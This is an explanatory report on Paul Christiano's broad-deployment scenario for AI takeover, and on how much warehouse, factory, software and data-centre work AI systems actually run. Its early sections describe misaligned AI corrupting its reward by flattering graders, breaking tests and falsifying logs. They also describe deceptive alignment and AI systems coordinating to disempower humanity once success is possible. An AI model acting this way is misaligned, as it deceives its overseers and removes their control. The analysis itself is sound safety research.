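# A world where AI systems run most of the economy: the scenario behind AI takeover arguments

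## What does the scenario describe, and what is it used to argue?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems permanently remove humanity's ability to control its future, by force or otherwise. Whether one could happen is a central dispute in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause great harm and how to prevent it. In the researcher Paul Christiano's scenario, AI systems come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions in many important parts of the economy and the state before anything bad happens. This report calls that condition broad deployment. Popular versions of the idea begin instead with a single brilliant machine that turns on its makers.

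*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes this world domain by domain. AI systems design and operate warehouses, factories, data centres and robots. They write the large majority of all code, handle complicated litigation, make most trades and run most investment firms, and they would fight any war that broke out. People still act in these fields, but they rely on AI systems to work out what is going on and advise them on strategy.

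In this scenario, an AI system runs a warehouse if it makes the operating decisions itself and people at most set its goals or review the results. If a manager makes the decisions with the system's help, the system only assists. Running something as complicated as a factory would take AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Christiano's world also has plenty of simpler systems that each do one job in a way people understand well.

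The scenario comes from a talk that Christiano gave in late February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, at the first Alignment Workshop, a meeting of 80 machine learning researchers. *Alignment workshop talks*, the notice that announced the recordings, says that people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised it. The event's own page, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023), dates the meeting to 27 and 28 February but lists the talk under the 26th. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. He later advised the US government on AI, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit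 that controls the company. He warned the workshop audience that his talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end" and would contain nothing technical.

### A world that people cannot follow

Christiano gave several reasons why people would find this world hard to understand. The AI systems would be fast and very numerous, and each would have seen far more data about its own field than any human has. He also expected AI systems to take over much of the work of fitting AI systems to new jobs, which currently requires somebody to understand both the system and the job fairly well. He conceded to a questioner that people would understand the world better if there were fewer systems and more human labour went into each deployment.

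He did not treat the lack of understanding as a disaster in itself. Most people have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that someone does. He said that even a data centre looks to him a bit like an organism, because it somehow recovers from damage by means he only half understands. In the future he described, however, no human knows the details any longer, because AI systems make most of the decisions.

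The rest of the argument depends on two consequences of this. The first is that developers come to rely on training on outcomes, which means rewarding an AI system for measured results without judging how it reached them. If people cannot judge whether a decision was sensible, they can still wait and see how it turned out. A neural network proposes an action, and the developers carry it out, measure what happened and decide how much they like the measurements. They turn that verdict into a score, called the reward, and an automatic process adjusts the network so that it proposes high-scoring actions more often.

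The other consequence is that if people are too slow or too ignorant to spot bad behaviour by an AI system, other AI systems have to spot it. Christiano extended this to ordinary law enforcement and to war, where decisions come quickly and each side tries to confuse the other.

### Position, motive and coincidence

The argument then takes three steps. The first is that AI systems would hold so many important posts that if all of them set out to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. This is a fairly modest claim. An audience member pointed out that a failure of the power grid would already kill a large fraction of humanity, and Christiano agreed that one can imagine cases in which the failure of every car would be enough to kill everyone. He had a narrower case in mind, in which AI systems that developers had built in a similar way all failed together. He thought that if every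 system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had turned on humanity at once in 2023, people would "probably be OK".

The second step is about motive, and Christiano called it the striking one. In this argument, a system "wants" a result if it reliably picks the actions that bring the result about, whether or not it has feelings or malice. Christiano described two ways a system could come to want control.

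One argument starts from training on outcomes. A system that picks whatever action earns the most reward may earn more by corrupting the measurement than by doing the job. In a mild case, it flatters the person who grades it. It might also write code that quietly breaks the tests people use to check the code, or falsify error logs. A bolder system could tamper with the program engineers use to log in to a server, so that nobody could later find out what had happened. In the extreme case, AI systems could jointly disempower humanity, after which no one could lower their scores.

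A questioner asked why a system would keep moving along that series towards more dangerous acts. Christiano did not really expect it to. A half-measure that people catch earns a low reward, so for a system that seeks reward it is a mistake. He expected some mistakes of this kind, followed by penalties. From the penalties, the system might learn not to misbehave, or it might learn only not to misbehave in ways that people will detect. The two would look identical until a large enough opportunity came along. He said he did not know which lesson the system would learn, and a good deal of the disagreement about takeover is over this question.

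In the other route, training might produce a system with a goal unrelated to reward, such as its own survival or making paper clips. If the system understands that a poor score would lead the training process to change it, it has a reason to score well during training and act on its real goal only later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Christiano spent little time on it, but he found both routes plausible and thought that having two made the worry more serious than either would alone.

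The third step addresses the objection that one misbehaving AI system is not much of a threat in a world full of them, because the others can oppose it or alert people. Christiano accepted this and asked what happens if they all misbehave together. Every system has reason to behave, whatever its goals, as long as a takeover would fail. Once a takeover could succeed, all of them have that option at the same time, and the most capable ones may all take it if they share a flaw. This is called a correlated failure, in which many AI systems fail in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause, such as similar training. He compared the dynamics to those of a human revolt or coup.

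Of these three claims, broad deployment supports only the one about position. If AI systems run the factories, write the code and do the police work, they are able to take control, and it is hard to see what more one would need to show. Whether any of them would try depends on how they were trained, and whether they would try together depends on how alike they are. Broad deployment does have some bearing on motive, because developers in a world that people cannot follow are under more pressure to train on outcomes. That method is risky, but the pressure to use it doesn't prove that it goes wrong.

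Christiano similarly said that his optimistic futures also include a point at which AI systems acting together could take over. In those futures, people wait until they are ready, and by then they have good reason to be confident that the systems would not try, either because the worry proved mistaken or because someone fixed the problem. He added that in good futures, AI systems also keep other AI systems in check.

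### How much he claimed

The talk is more hedged than its title. Christiano presented broad deployment of AI as the setting of the "single most likely scenario" for catastrophe, but said it was not the only one. He called his conclusions somewhat speculative and the outcomes fairly plausible rather than very likely. He put their chances at "tens of percent" but gave no date. His claim about position also assumed that people do not deliberately change how they deploy AI. He thought that if the problems were real, clear experimental evidence of them would probably appear in advance. None of the remedies he knew of seemed especially good to him, though many seemed worth trying.

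He also said that one could remove almost every element of the talk and still be left with some risk, because each element makes matters only a little worse. So someone who shows that courts will keep human lawyers, or that factories will automate slowly, has weakened the scenario but not ruled out the danger. This also makes the argument harder to test, because evidence about a single domain can't refute it.

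Christiano has since shifted his emphasis. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote mainly about AI systems that automate AI research and so improve very quickly, a danger that could arise before warehouses are automated. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that by November Christiano was describing the risk of takeover within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

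### Where the argument came from

Much of the 2023 talk grew out of Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like*. The post opens by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators, then tells two stories.

In the first, society slowly loses control over its direction because AI is best at goals that people can measure. Trial and error can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants. Christiano expected AI to widen this gap between achieving measurable goals and achieving what people want everywhere. Police forces would reduce the number of complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers wrongly persuaded them that their money was affecting the world. People would really get richer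 for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The second story ends abruptly. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. They would make themselves useful for years, until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack set off a cascade of failures from which people could not recover. Christiano also imagined a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect.

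The 2023 talk in effect joins the two stories. Measured reward, which explained a slow drift in 2019, now also gives AI systems a motive to seize control suddenly. The post is also more explicit that the scenario assumes "reasonably broad deployment of AI", which Christiano wrote becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence, is fast enough, he expected the same basic problems to arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

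In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) set out a related argument as a chain of premises, which makes the role of deployment easier to see. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, engineering or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

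| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
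| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave a range from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%. These figures don't conflict with Christiano's "tens of percent", which had no deadline.

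Three of Carlsmith's six premises involve deployment, and he counts a system as deployed once it leaves testing and gains some influence on the real world, even if that influence consists of people following its instructions. An AI system advising one government would qualify, and none of the premises requires AI systems to run most of the economy.

Broad deployment matters most to the fifth premise, that a damaging failure would grow into a permanent loss of control. Carlsmith observed that a misaligned system could take over a factory, power grid or weapons system more easily if it was automated than if it needed human workers. He considered the human position "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth. But he expected that world to have much better defences than the world of 2021, including some AI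 systems, and he did not think that large-scale power-seeking was bound to succeed. His 40% estimate reflects doubt about whether automation would help misaligned systems seize control more than it would help people defend themselves.

### A scale for the domains

The scale below is this reference's own way to tell how far a particular field has moved towards such a world, since neither Christiano nor Carlsmith offered one. It sorts activities by who makes the decisions and who can check them, using warehouse stock ordering as the example.

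1. **AI assists.** The system forecasts demand, and a buyer decides what to order.
2. **AI acts after human approval.** The system draws up the order and sends it once the buyer has agreed.
3. **AI acts and people review results.** The system orders by itself, and a manager looks at costs and stock levels at the end of the month.
4. **AI acts and no person could check.** The system bargains with suppliers' AI systems in such volume, and for such intricate reasons, that no manager could tell its good decisions from its bad ones, even with full records and plenty of time.

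The last level differs from the one before it in what people are able to do, regardless of what they actually do. A firm whose managers could read the monthly figures but have stopped is still at the level of review, even though it reviews badly. Approval can also be a formality, if the buyer agrees to everything. An AI system can be said to run something only at the two higher levels. Christiano's world needs a great deal of activity at the highest level, since that is where other AI systems take over oversight.

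The scale doesn't measure how much of a field is automated, but Christiano spoke of *most* trades and the *large majority* of code. One fully automated warehouse is little evidence about warehouses in general, and a field can reach a high level for routine tasks while people still make the most important decisions.

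## How much of the work in warehouses and factories do AI systems run?

In the most automated warehouses, AI systems run some narrow tasks, such as directing robot traffic and choosing how to grip a parcel. People still do most of the handling there and step in when something goes wrong. Factories hold more than twice as many robots as they did seven years ago, but most of those robots use little AI and repeat movements that engineers programmed.

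That difference matters for Christiano's scenario because his worries about motive and correlated failure apply to learned models. When a machine runs a fixed program, engineers have written down what it should do in each case, so it can break down but can't acquire a goal. A learned model picks up its behaviour from data, and nobody may be able to say exactly why it takes one action rather than another.

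Amazon calls itself the world's largest operator of mobile robots, and it announced its millionth robot in 2025. Most of the robots in its warehouses only carry things. Several thousand, under 1% of the total, are arms that can grip a product or a parcel. That figure comes from Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), which draws on an interview that Scott Dresser, Amazon's vice-president for robotics, gave to Ars Technica in October. The company also employs more than 1.5 million people, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

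### One book through an Amazon warehouse

Amazon's warehouse in Kent, Washington, can handle more than a million items a day and has about 3,500 staff. Stroh (2026) described a walk through it in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*, an article for the trade publication Supply Chain Dive.

The book arrives by truck, and staff unload it onto a conveyor belt. It travels in a plastic bin to a workstation, where an employee places it in a pod, a tall set of shelves divided into compartments. A low robot called Hercules then drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to a fenced storage area.

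When a customer orders the book, a Hercules robot brings the pod to a picking station. A projector lights up the right part of the shelves, and an employee takes the book out and puts it in another bin. This step is hard for machines because a single Amazon warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and each compartment contains a jumble of them held in by elastic bands.

Sometimes a mobile robot stalls, or something lands on the floor in its path. Employees called amnesty floor monitors then restart the robot or clear the obstruction. ("Amnesty" is Amazon's word for dropped items.)

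An order for one book follows an automated route to packing, where a machine can measure the book and apply the right amount of wrapping. If the order also includes a mug, an employee packs the two together, and software suggests the box size. Employees then take the parcel to the loading dock.

So people handle the book at least four times even if nothing goes wrong, but they make fewer of the decisions than this suggests. Software chooses which item the person at the picking station takes, where they look for it and which pod comes next. In the scale's terms, the software at Kent therefore does a fair amount of the running, which a count of jobs wouldn't show.

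### Who decides at each layer

Software helps decide where the book goes before it reaches Kent. Supply Chain Management Review's *A visit to Amazon’s robotic fulfillment center* reports that, at the time of the visit, Amazon's algorithms were spreading more than 100 million items across 185 warehouses so that orders would arrive on time. Ordinary optimisation methods can do much of this, so it is weak evidence of AI. Inside a warehouse, Amazon scatters goods fairly randomly among the pods, which makes it less likely that two workstations will need the same pod at once.

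Robot routing has moved further towards learned models. In 2025 Amazon introduced DeepFleet, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then applied to particular tasks) that coordinates the movements of its mobile robots. Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* quotes Dresser comparing it to a traffic management system for a congested city. Amazon said DeepFleet would make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient. That is a large gain across a million robots, but it also implies that the older software was already routing them fairly efficiently.

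Gripping is the layer with the best evidence. Robin is an arm with suction cups that lifts parcels one at a time from a jumbled pile. Engineers first tried simple rules, such as taking the largest parcel or the highest one. These often failed because a large parcel may have a small one on top of it, and the highest point may be the corner of a mostly buried box. In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) describe the model they trained on production records to replace these rules. It estimates the chance that each possible grip will succeed. Software then ranks the grips and checks the most promising for collisions before the arm moves.

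Amazon compared a learned model for choosing grips with its best hand-written strategy in production, over about 1.16 million picks each. The model succeeded 93.73% of the time and the hand-written strategy 92.28%, so the model cut failures by nearly a fifth. The model learns from records of which grips worked, which is a mild form of the training on outcomes that Christiano worried about. But the conditions are unusually safe, because the model chooses only the grip, anyone can see a dropped parcel, and the arm has no obvious way to falsify the count.

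Putting single products onto crowded shelves is harder. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe an Amazon robot for this job that divides the decisions among people, learned models and fixed rules:

- **A person** takes each item out of its bin, checks it for damage, rejects kinds that the robot can't handle (such as liquids) and puts the rest on a belt that feeds three robots.
- **Learned models** work out from camera images what is in each compartment, despite the elastic bands.
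- **A planner**, partly a hand-written rule and partly learned predictions of success, matches one of up to 32 waiting items to a compartment.
- **A fixed set of movements**, such as sweeping the contents sideways with a thin aluminium plank, makes room for the item.

If the robot can't make enough space, the item goes back to the queue. The robot matched people in speed and in how tightly it packed the shelves. It had completed over 500,000 stows when Hudson and colleagues wrote, while Amazon's employees did the same task by hand more than 14 billion times a year.

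Amazon's Vulcan robots also take products out of the pods. The company assigns them the highest and lowest compartments, which workers would otherwise reach from a ladder or by bending, and leaves the middle rows and more difficult items to people. According to Huxiu's summary of a paper by the Vulcan picking team, the robots received 6,561 requests in an early trial between January and March 2025, all already screened for suitability. They tried to extract the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690, or 91% of attempts and about 71% of requests.

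Most of the gap arose before the robot reached for the item. In 19.4% of requests, the robot could not handle the elastic band or the software found no reliable way to grasp the product. The software then released the pod and sent the job to a human workstation, which required another trip by a mobile robot and possibly added congestion. These results are nearly two years old and may understate what the robots can do now.

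People remain responsible for exceptions, both on the floor and in management. Amazon has also built an AI agent for its site managers, but so far it only advises them. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes the agent, Project Eluna, as helping operators make better-informed decisions.

### What Amazon plans

Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms during 2026 and to expand the use of its Vulcan robot in 2027. It is also setting up new sites in Texas and Indiana to build robots. Tucson Post's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands* reported that in June 2026 the company announced a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses and unveiled a robot that responds to conversational instructions.

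Some of these plans will fail. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robotic arms, alongside Eluna in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, though the company said it would keep using the underlying technology.

The human share could still shrink faster than the small number of arms suggests. Hudson and colleagues designed their robot to stow 300 items an hour for more than 20 hours a day, or about 2.2 million a year. At that rate, roughly 5,100 robots could do 80% of Amazon's stowing, the share of items that the design is meant to cover. This is a best case that leaves out breakdowns and seasonal peaks, and each group of three robots would still need a person to feed it. But 5,100 is a small number for a company with a million robots. Amazon's main obstacle is probably the arms' reliability, which a better AI model could improve without much new hardware.

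### Factories

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that does jobs such as welding, lifting or assembly. It counts as a robot whether or not it uses AI.

In a typical factory, engineers design the product and the production line using software and simulations. Scheduling software turns orders, stocks and machine capacity into a plan, which a human planner can overrule when a delivery is late. The machines mostly run fixed programs, since a line that makes the same weld thousands of times a day needs to be predictable. Learned models suit inspection better. A camera system can learn what a scratch looks like from pictures of good and faulty parts, while people set the standard for rejecting a part and check the doubtful ones. Repair still depends on technicians, because even if a model detects that a bearing is wearing out, someone has to open the machine and replace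 it.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts the world's factory robots every year. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number in use grew by 9% in 2025 and forecasts 655,000 new robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) give IFR's figures for density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The table covers the five largest markets.

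| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | over 600,000 | +11% | 152 |

China installs more robots than the rest of the world combined, but its manufacturing workforce is so large that it ranks only 19th for robot density, the number of robots per factory employee. It has about 52 factory employees per robot. Its density has risen by 147% since 2020, and at that pace it would need nine or ten more years to reach the present level of South Korea, which still has more than nine employees per robot.

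However, robot density is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Amazon has roughly two robots for every three employees, about six times South Korea's ratio, but people still pick most of the goods. The two ratios cover different kinds of machine, and Amazon's employees include many who never enter a warehouse.

### Factories in the dark

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory has so few people on the floor that it could run with the lights off. To judge how automated such a factory is, readers need to know how long the line runs unattended, which steps it covers, and how many people work out of sight, for example in the control room, in maintenance or in a building next door. They would need these details before taking China's widely publicized dark factories as proof that Christiano's world has arrived in one country.

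Some individual plants may have almost no workers, but the national figures show that such plants can't be typical. New robots in China go mainly to a few industries. According to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electronics, carmaking, and metal and machinery together accounted for about 72% of the robots installed in China in 2025. Factories in those industries are probably well above the national average for robot use, and much of the rest of Chinese manufacturing must be below it.

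A more basic problem with using dark factories as evidence is that a machine tool can cut the same part all night on a fixed program, with no AI involved. Kent is brightly lit and full of people, but it may well be closer to Christiano's picture than a dark factory of programmed machines, because software already directs its staff and learned models can take over that software's decisions.

### Who designs the machines

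In Christiano's scenario, AI systems design warehouses, factories and robots as well as operating them. There is much less evidence of AI doing the design than the operation. Amazon's engineers worked out how to make the Hercules robot a third lower than its predecessor with half as many parts. The paper on the stowing robot has 37 human authors, who explain their design choices at length, including a gripper that deliberately doesn't resemble a hand. Both robots predate the current generation of AI models, so they show how people designed good robots but are little evidence of what AI could design today.

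Hudson and colleagues chose several specialised machines over one general-purpose robot because each can be more reliable at its own task and they can all work at the same time. Companies that build humanoid robots have made the opposite choice. A humanoid could in principle move between jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace, but in a warehouse it would have to compete with cheaper equipment built for a single task. Sales of humanoids are weak evidence that they work in factories, since a buyer may want one for research or display.

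In robot design, training has begun to replace some of the rules that engineers write, though people still decide what machine to build and what it is for. Engineers used to write the rules by which Robin chose a parcel, and now the model learns from data which parcel to choose. Amazon also uses a foundation model on Sparrow, an arm that consolidates leftover stock, partly so that engineers don't have to write separate rules for every kind of product. IFR expects easier programming to bring robots to new customers.

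### Where the sector stands on the scale

Amazon's fleet routing and Robin's choice of grip are at the third level, where AI acts and people review the results. Nobody approves each route or grip in advance. The stowing and picking robots also act without approval, but they do a much smaller share of the work, and people take over when they fail. Project Eluna is at the first level because it only assists. Factory robots with fixed programs don't belong on the scale, because engineers made the decisions when they wrote the programs.

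Amazon is also well ahead of ordinary practice. Stroh notes that employees in a typical warehouse still walk to the shelves. The first level therefore best fits the sector as a whole, though a few high-volume tasks are at the third.

None of these tasks has reached the highest level, at which no person could check the system's decisions. Routing comes closest, since no manager could follow thousands of robots as they move. But an engineer could replay the shift from a full record and compare the travel times with those of another method. Checking is fairly easy in a warehouse because the results are physical, such as whether the book reached the customer on time. It would become much harder if the AI system that directed the robots also kept the inventory records, because staff could then confirm what was in the building only by counting the stock on the shelves.

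## How much of the world's code and computing do AI systems run?

Software is the part of the economy closest to Christiano's picture. AI writes more than 90% of the new code at one leading AI company, and agents do a growing share of the research behind the next models. People at AI companies still set the research priorities and decide what to release. The evidence from outside the AI industry is older and less complete, and it doesn't show that AI writes the large majority of all code. AI also controls some data centre operations, such as cooling, but technicians still do the physical repairs.

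### What the 90% figure counts

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Each engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the 2024 daily average.

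The first number depends on how the company counts code that Claude drafted and an engineer then rewrote, and press reports of the filing don't explain the rule. Even a strict count would measure only who wrote the code, and an engineer who asks for a feature, rejects two attempts and accepts the third has made most of the decisions without writing any of it.

A 45-fold rise in code does not mean a 45-fold rise in progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that if engineers had to do a fixed amount of other work for each piece of code, faster coding could raise the amount of code only so far. If that other work took half of their time, for example, the amount of code could at most double. A 45-fold rise therefore suggests that engineers now produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before, such as quick tests of doubtful ideas. In a 2025 post,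 the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research guessed, for much the same reason, that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of their code. That guess was about weaker models than today's.

### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic's second measure is closer to showing who runs the work. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the measure weights each task by the time it would take a human and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The result would be too high if Claude overrated its role.

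Anthropic published this estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, noted that the publication came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown.

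The 90% and 26% figures are compatible because Claude can write nearly all the code in a project that a person planned, broke into pieces and corrected along the way. The 26% figure is a better measure of how much AI systems run, and it has grown faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the gain may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

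Agents' success varies a great deal with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Part of the difference is probably that a stalled training run usually gives a clear signal, while inference code has to be both correct and fast on very large numbers of chips.

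By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI sorted the agents' work into phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and the monitoring of runs also grew, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over the previous six months.

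The planning share may not stay small. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

All these figures come from companies describing themselves. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. METR had no controlled experiment to rely on, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Still, the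 pace would probably not have nearly doubled if the extra code were mostly waste.

### Code outside the AI companies

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months, according to The Information. His company has since reached that level. AI companies are unusual, though, because their engineers build the tools, get the newest models first and can spend thousands of dollars a day on them.

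Two broader estimates exist, but both are old for such a fast-moving field. Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in public projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. They estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the functions that American contributors published in the programming language Python at the end of 2024. In January 2026 Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, published a survey of more than 1,100 professional developers, who said that AI had generated or helped with 42% of the code they committed (saved to a project's shared record). The two numbers don't form a trend, because the first comes from a detector and the second from developers' impressions, and the second includes code that AI only helped with.

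Use has risen since then. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic noted that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. But adoption is uneven among people who write code as part of another job. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

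AI may well write most of the world's new code by now. The public evidence can't support a claim of a "large majority" because it lacks recent figures from banks, hospitals, manufacturers and governments. These shares also cover only new code. A bank may add mostly AI-written code this year and still process its payments with programs that people wrote decades ago.

### Who decides what goes live

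New code passes through several stages before it affects anyone. Suppose an online shop is charging some customers twice. An agent finds the fault and writes a correction in a separate copy of the program. Automated tests run, and then a reviewer reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the official version. A person or program then deploys that version to the computers that serve customers, often starting with a small fraction of them. If complaints rise, the team goes back to the old version.

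In the sense that matters for Christiano's scenario, whoever controls merging and deployment runs the software. An agent that writes all the code but needs a person's agreement to merge it is at the second level of the scale, where AI acts after human approval. Anthropic describes such a case, in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. At OpenAI, too, people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

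Approval is a useful check only if the reviewer understands the change, which is difficult when there is so much code to review. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading a colleague's code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in this position can hire reviewers, leave changes waiting, read less carefully or have AI do some of the reviewing, and the last two take the least time and money.

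Ordinary firms seem to review AI-generated code fairly loosely. In a survey by Sonar, which profits when people worry about unchecked code, 96% of developers didn't fully trust such code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. A colleague or an automatic test may catch what the first developer missed.

AI reviewers would help with ordinary bugs. They offer less protection against the correlated failures in Christiano's argument, because a reviewer built from the same model that wrote the code may share its blind spots or, in the worst case, its goals. Tests written by that model have the same weakness. For now, a skilled person with enough time can read a disputed change and work out what it does, so little of this code has reached the highest level of the scale.

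### Inside a data centre

All this software runs in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of computers. Operating a data centre involves at least five jobs, and AI does much more in some than in others.

**Cooling** is the clearest case of operators handing control to AI. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which fans, pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. The settings of this equipment interact, so the cheapest combination changes with the weather and the workload. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that a machine-learning model had cut the energy Google used for cooling by up to 40%. That system made recommendations, and operators decided whether to follow them. In 2018 DeepMind and Google described a successor that controlled the equipment directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would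 affect energy use, and chose the best one within safety limits. A separate local control system checked the action before carrying it out, and operators could take back control at any time. The average saving was around 30%. Google had therefore reached the third level of the scale five years before Christiano's talk.

**Power** relies much more on fixed automation. If the grid supply fails, batteries carry the load until generators start. The switch has to happen almost at once and in the same way every time, so engineers have little reason to use a model whose behaviour they can't fully predict.

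**Job scheduling** means choosing which computer runs which program. A poor choice can leave a machine with idle processors but no free memory, so it can't accept more work. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and improves algorithms, had found a better scheduling rule. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which is a lot of hardware at that scale, and was short enough for engineers to read. AI designed the rule, people approved it, and a fixed program now applies it. This complicates the contrast between learned models and fixed programs in factories, because AI can shape a system without running as part of it.

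**Fault repair** covers both software and hardware. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. When hardware fails, an agent can diagnose the fault, move the work to another machine and open a ticket, but a technician has to replace the burnt-out power supply or leaking pipe.

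**Security** covers locks, guards, and software that controls who can log in and what they can do. Automated tools can check far more records for suspicious activity than people could read. Access decisions matter most for the takeover argument because whoever grants access can also withdraw it.

### Designing the chips

Chip design is partly programming. Engineers use a specialised language to describe what a circuit should do, software converts the description into components, and other software arranges them on the chip. The design then goes through long rounds of checking, because nobody can patch a wiring mistake after manufacture.

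AI has contributed at both ends of this process. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a model to lay out large blocks of circuitry in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). They reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those human experts took months to produce, and Google used the method for its own AI chips. Researchers dispute the size of the advantage. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues found in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) that older methods often did better. The Google team replied that the comparison had left out the model's preliminary training and given it too little computing power.

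In each case people chose the chip's purpose and overall structure, and AI improved one step. Much of chip design consists of writing and testing code, so better coding agents should help with it fairly directly. They should help less directly with manufacturing, which requires specialised factories with large human workforces.

### Maintaining the machines they run on

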